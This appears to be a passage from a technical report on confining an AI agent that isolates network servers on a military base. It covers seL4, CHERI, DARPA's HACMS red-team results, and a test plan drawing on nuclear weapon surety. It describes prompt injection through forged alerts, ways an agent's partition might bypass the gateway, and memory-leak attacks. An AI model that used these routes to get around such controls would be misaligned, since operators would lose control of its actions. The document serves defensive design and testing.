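200 × 0.5 ÷ 8 = 12.5.

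People can therefore concentrate on long-lived credentials. The administrator's password, the signing keys and the keys in the safe deserve something like code 1, with a named owner, a serial number and a manual inventory. The agent's tokens are closer to code 7, since the token service that generates them can also account for them.

COMSEC reporting is also too slow for tokens. A controlling authority that receives a report must decide whether to replace an edition that many units use. The thief with Drift's tokens exported Cloudflare's data in minutes. The base should therefore cancel a leaked token before investigating, and keep the slower COMSEC procedure for the administrator's password, which is more like a key edition.

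The duty to report does carry over. A technician who pastes the password into a conversation with the agent should have to report it immediately, and so should a supplier that loses a customer's tokens. Salesloft's notice of 20 August 2025, which left out the theft of Drift's tokens, would have broken such a rule. The Navy's category of dangerous practices is also useful, because it gets people to record lapses that haven't yet caused a loss. On the base, a credential without an owner or past its replacement date could count as a dangerous practice.

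Signed receipts are the weakest part of the comparison. The radio room's signature shows where canister 18 is, but a harness's receipt for a bearer token shows only who got the first copy. A private key generated inside a hardware module is closer to the canister because the module never releases it, so the register can list the module's location and staff can inspect it there. For anything that a program can copy, the register should omit location, and the accounting should rely on the record of use.

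## Building on seL4 and CHERI

The base's register relies on the network controller's log, and the controller relies on the gateway to refuse bad requests. Each of these is a program, and a program is only as trustworthy as the software and hardware it runs on. If the gateway runs on ordinary Linux, an intruder who takes over the kernel can read the administrator's password from the gateway's memory, switch off its checks and delete the evidence, even if the gateway's own code has no bugs.

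The same problem affects sandboxes, which confine the programs an agent runs. *SideKernel* (2026) sorts them by where the boundary lies. Containers share the kernel of the machine they run on, so a flaw in that kernel can let the agent's programs out. The paper also reports, on informal evidence, that most people who use AI coding agents run no sandbox at all.

In 1972 Anderson's panel wanted a security check small enough to analyze completely, and no commercial system had one. Two later projects come much closer. seL4 is a very small kernel with mathematical proofs of its behavior, and CHERI builds capabilities into the processor.

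### A kernel that requires a capability for everything

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it contains only the part of an operating system that must have full control of the machine. It has about 10,000 lines of C. Drivers, file systems and network software run above it as ordinary programs.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains how the kernel uses the capabilities it keeps in its own memory. A program can't stop another program's thread (a running sequence of instructions) without a capability for that thread. To send a message, a program needs a send capability for an endpoint, a kind of mailbox, and the receiver needs a receive capability for the same endpoint. A program that starts with only one send capability and its own memory can compute and send messages to that mailbox, but it can't access anything else.

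Computer-checked proofs cover several properties:

- **Correctness.** The C code does what its specification says and nothing more. This rules out common faults such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its memory.
- **Binary correctness.** On some processors, the machine code also matches the C code, so a faulty compiler can't undermine the first proof.
- **Authority confinement.** No program ever gains more authority than the access policy predicts.
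- **Integrity.** No program can change data that the policy doesn't let it change.
- **Confidentiality.** No program can learn another's data without permission.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the team needed about two person-years to design and write the seL4 kernel and 11 more to prove it correct, in about 480,000 lines of proof. Passing a message took 227 processor cycles, only slightly more than the 206 in an unverified kernel of the same family.

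seL4's website says that nobody has found a correctness defect in the verified code since the team finished that proof in 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. The project is reporting on itself, but its code is public and outsiders would have every reason to announce a counterexample.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs apply only if certain assumptions hold. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them, and several matter for the base.

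The seL4 proofs do not cover about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of startup code, which people have reviewed by hand. If an intruder replaces the kernel before the machine starts, the proofs do not apply to the replacement, though attestation could detect the change.

The hardware must behave as modeled. Devices that write directly to memory, such as many network cards and graphics processors, could overwrite the kernel. Either their drivers need verification too, or the machine needs a hardware filter that limits which memory the devices can reach.

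The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing, and a program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports a test in which researchers used such a weakness to read Linux kernel memory on one processor at 338 bytes per second. At that rate, a 20-character password would take

20 ÷ 338 ≈ 0.06 seconds

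if the attacker knew where it was, and searching a megabyte for it would take about 52 minutes. The test attacked Linux, but seL4's proofs don't rule out leaks of this kind.

Someone also has to configure the system correctly. A real system can have tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, too many to set up by hand, so engineers describe the components and their connections, and a tool generates the detailed configuration. For some configurations, the tools also prove that the result matches the description. If the description mistakenly connects the agent to the network card, seL4 will allow the access.

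Fisher and colleagues describe a project that tested C compilers with random programs and reported 325 bugs. The few in CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, were in a part that nobody had verified and in its model of the hardware, which are the kinds of places where faults tend to remain after verification.

### Rebuilding a quadcopter and a helicopter

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. The program tested it on a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself.

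DARPA's *HACMS* says the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code in Ivory, a new language that prevents memory errors. They also proved that the aircraft would drop any malformed or unauthenticated message and would eventually act on any valid one that reached it.

Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the helicopter. Its mission computer, which talked to the ground and ran the camera, had 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 10,000 lines, proving all of it correct would have taken about 96 person-years. They instead rebuilt it in stages:

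1. They ran the whole system, unchanged, in a virtual machine on seL4. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system.
2. They divided it into separate virtual machines with narrow connections between them.
3. They rewrote the critical parts, such as the code that authenticates commands, as small programs that run directly on seL4. The camera software stayed on Linux in its own partition.
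4. They assessed the security of the whole from the connections and the quality of each part.

The first step alone adds no security, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, because an intruder who breaks into the virtual machine still controls everything in it. Putting an AI agent, its passwords and its tools together in one virtual machine has the same weakness.

### What the red team did

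DARPA hired a red team of professional hackers to attack both aircraft before and after the work. The team had the source code and design documents, and Fisher says in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the team also attended design meetings.

| Test | Red team's access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original aircraft | Source code and documents, for six weeks | Took control of the quadcopter in flight and broke into the helicopter within an hour |
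| Rebuilt quadcopter, after the first phase | The same, attacking only by radio | Found no way in |
| Both aircraft, after the second phase | Also administrator access to the Linux partition | Destroyed the camera application but couldn't get out of the partition |
| Helicopter in flight, February 2017 | Rogue camera software and an infected USB stick | Compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect safe flight |

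The red team told the original quadcopter to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter itself. According to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, the red team quickly compromised the helicopter because of configuration and memory faults in outside components.

The second-phase test is the most useful for AI agents because it began with the intruder already inside. DARPA was confident enough to repeat it with people on board. In August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacking conference and invited the audience to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers, announced that nobody had succeeded.

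DARPA's claim that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition is too strong. Cofer and colleagues acknowledge that most of the tool that assembled the final software had no formal proof, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the link between the proofs and the security of the whole aircraft as informal. The helicopter's flight computer also kept a commercial operating system without such proofs and relied on the mission computer to shield it. Still, a skilled team with the source code and six weeks found nothing to exploit in the rebuilt parts, which is better evidence than exists for most secure systems.

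### What the exercise left out

The rules excluded physical access and attacks on the hardware because DARPA was concerned with remote attacks, which can hit many vehicles at once. PAL designers face almost the reverse problem, since their adversary may have the weapon in a workshop. We can therefore learn little from the results about defending against a thief who carries away the base's gateway.

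Jamming was also out of scope for HACMS. Software cannot guarantee that a radio message arrives, so HACMS could only require the aircraft to do something safe when it lost contact. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) presents an attack that reportedly threatens aircraft protected only by the HACMS approach.

The most important omission for AI agents is protection against harmful commands from authorized users. Cofer and colleagues assumed that such a user may give the aircraft any command, including one that destroys it. They wrote that if an attacker takes over an authorized user's identity, "no straightforward mitigation is possible". The base faces much the same problem when an agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in text it reads.

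### Capabilities in the processor

seL4 keeps programs apart, but it doesn't protect a program from its own mistakes. If the gateway has a memory fault, an agent that may only send it messages could exploit the fault with a carefully made message. CHERI addresses this weakness by changing pointers, the numbers that programs use to refer to places in memory.

An ordinary pointer is only an address. In CHERI it becomes a capability with four main parts:

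- the address;
- bounds, the lowest and highest addresses it may be used for;
- permissions, such as reading or writing;
- a validity tag, one hidden bit that programs can't set for themselves.

*Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) gives the size of a CHERI capability as 128 bits, double that of a normal 64-bit pointer, plus a tag. The processor compresses the bounds to make them fit.

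Suppose the gateway stores each incoming message in a 64-byte space at addresses 4000 to 4063, and the administrator's password is next to it, at 4064 to 4083. The gateway has a "repeat my message" function for testing connections, but a programmer forgot to check the requested length. The agent sends 10 characters and asks for 84 back. With an ordinary pointer, the gateway reads from 4000 to 4083 and returns the password. Heartbleed, a 2014 fault in widely used encryption software, leaked secret keys through a similar missing length check.

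With CHERI, the gateway's pointer looks like this:

```
address:      4000
bounds:       4000 to 4063
permissions:  read, write
tag:          1
```

| The program tries to | Result |
|---|---|
| Read 64 bytes from 4000 | Works |
| Read 84 bytes from 4000 | The processor stops the program at 4064 |
| Make a read-only copy for 4000 to 4009 | Works, and the copy is narrower |
| Widen that copy to 4083 | The tag becomes 0, so the copy is useless |
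| Write the same 128 bits as ordinary data and use them as a pointer | The tag is 0, so the processor refuses |

The last row shows an advantage of CHERI over tokens. If the gateway prints a pointer into a log, a thief gets only numbers, because the tag doesn't travel with the text. This protection works only within the machine, so the request to the network controller still needs a token or password.

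Stopping the program protects the password but also stops the gateway. An intruder who can make the agent repeat the bad request could keep the gateway down and server 417 connected past 02:30. So the gateway has to restart quickly, or handle each request in a small compartment that can fail without stopping the rest.

Another difficulty is that old pointers may remain after a program frees memory. CHERI systems can search memory for these pointers and clear their tags. Because every pointer is tagged, the search can find them all, whereas nobody can search every log and laptop for copies of a leaked token.

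### Protection and cost

Arm's Morello is the main test of CHERI on a fast processor. Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* announced the first boards in January 2022. Each has 64 GB of memory and four cores running at up to 2.5 GHz, according to *CAPIO* (2025), so it can run a full operating system.

Grisenthwaite (2022), of Arm, cites studies estimating that CHERI would have mitigated about two-thirds of the past memory-safety vulnerabilities they examined. Filardo, Laurie and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked on CHERI, say that memory faults make up the majority of critical security vulnerabilities. If CHERI mitigated the same share of critical memory-safety vulnerabilities, it would address more than a third of all critical vulnerabilities. It would not prevent a gateway from reading a request correctly and approving the wrong machine.

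The cost in speed is harder to pin down:

| Source of the figure | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Arm's general estimate in 2022 | 0–5%, more for programs with many pointers |
| Measured average on an improved Morello design | 5.70% |
| Estimate for that design with further compiler changes | 1.8–3.0% |
| Projection for an optimized processor | 2–3% |

The last three figures come from *Initial results*, part of *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture*. According to the report's *Caveats*, a first-generation chip and an immature compiler make prediction difficult. Engineers are still working on performance. Shaw (2026), in *CHERI performance (continued...)*, describes a change that looked promising in a software emulator but hadn't brought the expected gain on test hardware. Programs with many pointers slow down more because bigger pointers fill the processor's fast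 memory sooner. Even a 10% slowdown would hardly matter for a gateway that handles a few hundred requests a night.

Grisenthwaite also says that CHERI can isolate parts of a program with far less overhead than conventional methods. But the software has to use the hardware properly. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (2026) shows that on two operating systems for Morello, a malicious library could obtain a private key from the program that loaded it, even though the hardware worked as designed.

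### Where both stand in 2026

In June, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains seL4's proofs, completed the correctness proof on RISC-V processors for a version of seL4 that supports critical and less critical programs with different timing needs on one machine. In August, it completed the confidentiality proof for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design. It is working on proofs for machines that run a separate copy of the kernel on each processor core. Until it finishes, the strongest guarantees apply only to one core, which is enough for a gateway but limits larger systems.

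Collins Aerospace leads one of the teams in DARPA's current PROVERS program. DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems* describes the program as a 42-month effort to let ordinary developers use formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind such proofs. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran existing avionics software in a virtual machine on seL4 without changing the source code. The company says this gives attackers fewer ways in because the virtual machine exposes only one interface.

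A second program applies the tools to weapons already in service. The Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper drone as its first project, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025). Each project should last about 24 months and measure the cost, time and expertise it requires. DARPA is also working with the Army, the Navy and NASA.

The Pentagon's wider plans are unfinished. In the slides *Provable Security*, Shull (2026) says that a Senate committee told the department to write a strategy for moving DARPA's formal methods into regular use. Shull counts more than 20 successful transfers to military programs and lists the obstacles as a shortage of experts, a belief that the work costs too much and a lack of clear policy. Shull also proposes five levels of assurance. The lowest would require a contractor to describe the system's architecture accurately, and the highest would require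 proofs of security against a defined threat.

The HACMS results cover remote attacks on a few vehicles, under assumptions about the hardware, so they don't support DARPA's (2025) claim that its tools can prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities in nearly all of the department's present and future systems. Fisher and colleagues themselves wrote that formal methods "are not a magic wand".

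Proofs now take less human work, though, because AI can write much of them. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the Signal messaging app's encryption library, down to the machine code. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people must trust. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) applies AI agents to a small operating-system kernel. People still have to decide what the software should do, and a proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong.

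CHERI is less mature as a product, and Morello is a research platform. Microsoft designed a smaller version, CHERIoT, for the simple processors inside devices, and *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes it as evidence that the approach works where memory is scarce. *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (Today's Startup News, 2026) reported in September that the company had raised the money to scale up production of its CHERI chip, ICENI. RISC-V International, which maintains the open RISC-V processor design, has been drafting a standard form of CHERI so that different makers' chips can run the same software. Britain's defense laboratory has studied the obstacles to military use in *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025). A base could not yet easily replace its servers with CHERI machines, but a small CHERI chip might be adequate for a gateway.

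### An agent in a partition

Suppose the base builds its gateway machine on seL4, with these connections and no others:

```
agent partition (Linux, harness, scripts)  →  gateway
duty officer's console                     →  gateway
gateway (password and task rules)          →  network program
gateway                                    →  log program
network program                            →  network controller
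```

The gateway also returns a short answer to each request. The model runs on another computer, and the harness reaches it through a separate, restricted connection. This keeps the graphics processors, which write directly to memory, away from the gateway.

| What goes wrong | What happens |
|---|---|
| A hostile script takes over Linux in the agent's partition | seL4 keeps it there, though it can still send requests to the gateway |
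| The script tries to read the password or alter the log | It fails, because the partition has no capability for either |
| The agent asks to isolate the command post | The gateway refuses. seL4 only delivers the message |
| A malformed request triggers a memory fault in the gateway | seL4 doesn't prevent this. CHERI would probably stop the gateway before it leaked anything |
| The gateway's rules contain a mistake | Neither seL4 nor CHERI notices |
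| A forged alert leads the agent to isolate server 417 | The request succeeds, because the agent has permission |

The first two rows are a big improvement on a gateway that shares Linux with the agent. The staff can also work out the worst case beforehand, without predicting what the model will do or what an intruder will write. Authority confinement means that the agent's partition can never gain a connection missing from the policy, so the agent can act only through the gateway or its own link to the model.

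For the fifth row, the base could use a check with its own proof. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) presents one that runs in isolation on seL4 and accepts a request exactly when the policy allows it. The paper lists nine assumptions. The check would catch errors like ScopeGate's acceptance of "not a number" as a payment amount, as long as the written policy excluded that value. But if someone mistakenly listed the command post among the permitted machines, the check would let the agent isolate it, because the policy allows it.

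None of these tools can prevent the case in the last row, or stop a bad firewall rule that the agent requests because of planted text. In both cases the kernel delivers the request, the processor finds every pointer valid, and the gateway applies its rules correctly. The grant itself has to provide the defense, for example by requiring the duty officer to confirm each firewall rule.

The agent's partition might also flood the gateway with requests. The staff can limit the partition's processor time and give the duty officer's console a separate mailbox, which the gateway reads first. Then a misbehaving agent delays its own requests but not the officer's.

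The network controller itself probably runs ordinary supplier software, which the base may be unable to replace. The staff therefore still have to close the controller's web console and the other ways around the gateway.

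## Testing the finished system

Once the gateway is running, the staff need evidence that the agent cannot get around it and that the duty officer can still isolate a server in time. Someone who didn't build the system should test it. The tester should have the design documents, the source code and administrator access inside the agent's partition, as DARPA's red team had when it attacked the rebuilt aircraft.

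### The test list

The assessor works in the daytime with two spare machines, so that a failed test doesn't disconnect a real one. One stands in for server 417, and the staff register the other under the same rules as the command post.

| Test | What the assessor does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Expired token | Reads the server's status one minute before the token expires and five minutes after | Only the earlier request works |
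| Token for another service | Presents a valid help-desk token with the scope `admin` | The controller refuses it |
| Replayed token | Copies a live token from the harness to a laptop and uses it there | The controller refuses it and alerts the staff |
| Oversized child grant | Tries to give the log reader the firewall permission, then more calls than the parent has, then a later expiry | Every attempt fails |
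| Second route | From the agent's partition, tries the controller's web console, maintenance login and backup account, and the network switches | Every attempt fails |
| Cancellation in mid-task | Cancels the token while the agent is using it | Requests stop working within a set time, such as five seconds |
| Repeated bad requests | Makes the agent ask three times to isolate the command-post machine | All three fail, and the agent loses its access but the duty officer doesn't |
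| Broken check | Stops the program that applies the gateway's rules | No request gets through until it restarts |

A controller with an unplugged cable would pass most of these tests because it refuses every request. So the assessor should first send a valid request and confirm that it succeeds, then change one thing and confirm that the request fails. The log should also record the right reason for the refusal.

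If the agent's tools use the Model Context Protocol, the assessor can also test whether the harness rejects a login response that names the wrong issuer. The protocol's July 2026 version requires the client to check the issuer whenever a login response names one, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol.

The OpenID Foundation's *FAPI 2.0 Conformance Tests Support DPoP* announces a ready-made test suite for signed proofs, including the unpredictable values that a service can require in them. A certificate from such a suite covers the product, but the base could still have configured its controller to accept tokens without proofs, so the replay test remains necessary.

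Most of these checks are ordinary code that gives the same answer to the same input, so varying the input reveals much more than repeating a test. For the child grant, the assessor should try exactly the parent's limit, one call more, a negative number, and the "not a number" value that got past ScopeGate's prototype. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao made nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session, and AgentCap refused them all. Nine attempts would be weak evidence about a language model, but they are reasonable evidence about fixed rules, especially alongside the project's 593 automated tests.

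Timing is an exception. Two agents that request the last permitted isolation at the same instant may both get it in one run out of a hundred, so the assessor should repeat that test many times.

The lockout also needs testing with the base's own settings. In AgentCap's tests, an agent was quarantined after one to ten anomalies, depending mostly on how much each one lowered its trust score.

### Timing a cancellation

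A test program measures the delay by reading the spare server's status once a second with the agent's token. If the assessor cancels the token at 10:00:00 and the last successful read is at 10:00:04, the delay is between four and five seconds.

The assessor then cuts the link between the token service and the controller and repeats the test. With the link down, a cancelled token should keep working until it expires, and the duty officer should know this before an incident.

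The base can tolerate a five-second delay for the narrow token. A program with the administrator's password could isolate 100 machines in that time, at 20 requests a second.

The assessor should also cancel a token immediately after an isolation request and check that the records show whether the isolation happened.

### Authorized work under pressure

A system that refused everything would pass every attack test, so the list also needs tests of authorized work:

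1. **Load.** The assessor floods the gateway from the agent's partition and the token service from another machine, while the duty officer orders an isolation. The agent should finish well within 30 minutes.
2. **Issuer lost after issue.** The assessor disconnects the token service one minute after it issues a token. The agent should still complete the job.
3. **Issuer lost before issue.** The agent can't get a token, so the duty officer should be able to fetch the emergency key and isolate the server by hand before the deadline.
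4. **Different orders of work.** One run reads the server's status and then isolates it, and another reads it again afterward. Both are legitimate, so both should succeed.

Zhou and Zhang recommend counting how often a system wrongly rejects a permitted plan. They also warn against tests that expect one fixed sequence of steps, because an agent can often complete the same task in several authorized ways.

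### What the agent could have done

Suppose the agent has the administrator's password and works for a month without a mistake, only reading the status of flagged servers and isolating them. It could have disconnected the command post on any of those days, though anyone watching would have concluded that the system was safe.

Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that an evaluation must cover both what the agent did and the unauthorized effects that remained possible. A normal run can leave excess access unused, and it may include none of the timeouts or simultaneous requests that expose faults. They state the requirement as a comparison of two sets:

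effects that the controls allow ⊆ effects that the approved policy permits.

For the job on server 417, the policy permits two combinations of machine and action. The narrow token allows the same two, so it passes. The password allows 8,000, which is 7,998 more than the policy permits, so it fails however well the agent behaves.

To list the harmful actions that remain possible, the assessor starts with every account and key the controller accepts, works out which ones the agent could reach, and writes down what each allows. The assessor then crosses out everything the policy permits. The staff either block each remaining action or record who accepted the risk and why. The list should also include totals, such as how many servers the agent could isolate in one night.

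The list of permitted commands is only as good as the staff's knowledge of what each action does. If isolating server 417 also resets a switch that serves the command post, the list won't show it. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which describe everything an operation may read, send or change. A contract that omits an effect could hide harm, and one that includes an effect that can't happen could lead the system to block legitimate work. A supplier's update can also change what a command does without changing its name.

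### AgentCap's policy analyzer

Software can do part of this listing. Before anyone uses a policy, AgentCap's analyzer checks which permissions an agent could hold at the same time, whether any such combination would let the agent read sensitive data and send messages outside, and whether the agent can get every permission that a legitimate job needs.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran the analyzer on a customer-service policy with eight permissions. It found that the policy forbade six of the 28 possible pairs and that no agent could combine sensitive data with outside communication. It also found that no agent could get the permission `delete_customer`, because the rule about which permissions an agent must already hold conflicted with the rule about which ones it may not hold together. After the researchers corrected a similar fault in their banking policy, the analyzer found nine forbidden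 pairs among 55, no route for leaking data, and no obstacle to any of the policy's six jobs.

Attack tests would probably never have revealed the `delete_customer` fault, since a permission that nobody can get looks secure. The base could easily make the same mistake. One rule might require an agent to have current access to server 417's logs before it changes the firewall. Another might forbid any agent to hold both permissions, because planted text in the logs could influence the firewall change. Each rule is sensible, but together they prevent any agent from changing the firewall, and the staff might discover this only during an intrusion.

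The analyzer checks only the policy, not the rest of the installation, so it can't find the controller's forgotten web console. It also checks only permissions held at the same time, so it misses data an agent read under a token that has since expired.

### What 949 clean trials show

AgentCap with GPT-5.4 stopped all 949 attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. To see how much this shows, suppose that each attack has the same chance p of succeeding and that the trials are independent. The chance of 949 failures in a row is then (1 − p)⁹⁴⁹. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

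p = 1 − 0.05^(1/949) ≈ 0.32%.

If no attack succeeds in testing, 3 divided by the number of trials approximates the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate. At a rate of 0.32%, an intruder who planted text in all 200 alerts of one night would have about a 47% chance of at least one success.

The trials weren't fully independent, because the 949 cases reuse 97 user tasks. If all the cases that share a task succeeded or failed together, the evidence would amount to only 97 independent trials, and the limit would rise to about 3%. The right limit is probably between that and the original figure.

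A larger difficulty is that the calculation covers only attacks like those in the benchmark. If the policy's author forgets to mark one field as untrusted, an intruder who finds the mistake may succeed nearly every time. Even a million trials would miss the mistake if none of them used that field.

The same formula applies to authorized work. At 95% confidence, ten successful drills in a row would still be consistent with a true failure rate of about 26%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 successes in a row.

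### How weapon designers reach one in a million

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), the companion to its use-control order, sets these limits for accidental detonation:

- In normal conditions, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- In an accident, such as a crash or fire, it must not exceed one in a million.
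- If the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

Showing by trials alone that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. That is impractical for weapons, since each trial could destroy one, but feasible for software. If a simulated attack takes a minute, a thousand copies of the system could run all three million in about two days. The attacks would still have to resemble what a real intruder does.

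Weapon designers have a similar problem with accidents. In *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, a Sandia paper, Donnell (2011) wrote that "it is impossible to test-in safety". Destructive tests cost too much, the facilities for many of them don't exist, and no number of them would be enough when nobody knows what the next accident will be like. Early designers assumed, for example, that a short circuit would turn a weapon into a dud, but later tests showed that damaged wiring and circuit boards behaved unpredictably and could pass electricity toward the firing circuits.

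Designers now rely on barriers whose behavior they can predict from basic physics. A barrier keeps electricity away from the parts that set off the weapon. Switches called stronglinks open a path through it only when they receive a particular pattern of signals, which lightning or a damaged wire is extremely unlikely to produce. The barrier also encloses a weaklink, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails early in a fire or crash. The weaklink should therefore disable the weapon before the barrier fails, and designers can make this argument without listing every possible fire.

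Independent barriers also reduce the amount of testing needed. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, modern weapons need two independent stronglinks with different patterns. If each stronglink would fail in one accident out of a thousand, and the failures were independent, both would fail in one accident out of a million. Showing a failure rate of at most one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure for each stronglink, so 6,000 trials and a good argument for independence could replace the three million needed to show one in a million directly.

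On the base, the harness and the controller can serve as two barriers. The assessor should switch off the harness's check and confirm that the controller still refuses to isolate the command-post machine, then do the reverse. The checks aren't independent if both read the same policy file, because one mistake in it defeats both. The Department of Energy prefers one safeguard as early as possible in a chain of events and another as late as possible, which fits having one check in the harness and another at the controller.

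The gateway can also have a weaklink. If only the rule-checking program can decrypt the administrator's password, the password becomes unusable when that program crashes.

### Accidents and deliberate bypass

The one-in-a-million limits don't apply to someone trying to defeat a PAL. Unlike a fire, a thief looks for the weakest point in a weapon, so the chance of a bypass depends on the thief's skill, tools and time. For use control, the Department of Energy instead sets classified delay times, which specify how long the equipment must hold up an adversary.

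Testers shouldn't claim that the base has a one-in-a-million chance of a successful intrusion. It would be more honest to report how long a skilled team worked, what access it had and how far it got.

### Reviews after the first test

A system that passes once can fail after the next update. The Department of Energy's August 2026 order on use control requires continuing reviews, which the base could adapt:

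| Requirement for nuclear weapons | Counterpart on the base |
|---|---|
| Periodically review the risks of unauthorized use and of denial of authorized use, and keep the results | Repeat the whole list, including the tests of authorized work, perhaps every three months |
| Periodically assess the controls against new threats and technology | Add newly discovered kinds of planted text and new ways to steal tokens |
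| Check that use-control devices meet their requirements and that nobody has altered them | Compare the gateway's software and rules with the approved versions |
| Conduct audits based on "competent, independent reviews", and record how staff resolved each finding | Bring in an assessor from outside the team, and give each failed test an owner and a date for retesting |

The order sets no interval for "periodically." The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) directive *Implementation and Evaluation of Controls to Prevent Deliberate Unauthorized Use*, written for an earlier version of the order, adds independent evaluations of work on nuclear explosives.

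According to Donnell, Sandia's designers have to prove that a design is safe, and everyone else challenges the proof aggressively, starting as early as possible. If the base's assessor had to prove the system unsafe instead, a short or careless test would count in the system's favor.

In its Force-on-Force program, the Defense Department also pairs engineering assessments with exercises in which security forces face a simulated attack. The base could likewise use the analyzer and the list of possible actions alongside a live red-team exercise.

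A weapon's lock may stay the same for years, but the supplier of the base's AI model might replace the model several times a year. The staff should therefore retest after every significant change as well as on a schedule. After a new model, they should repeat the planted-text trials. After a change to the rules, they should run the analyzer and the tests of fixed limits. After a controller update, they should search again for second routes and check what each command now does.
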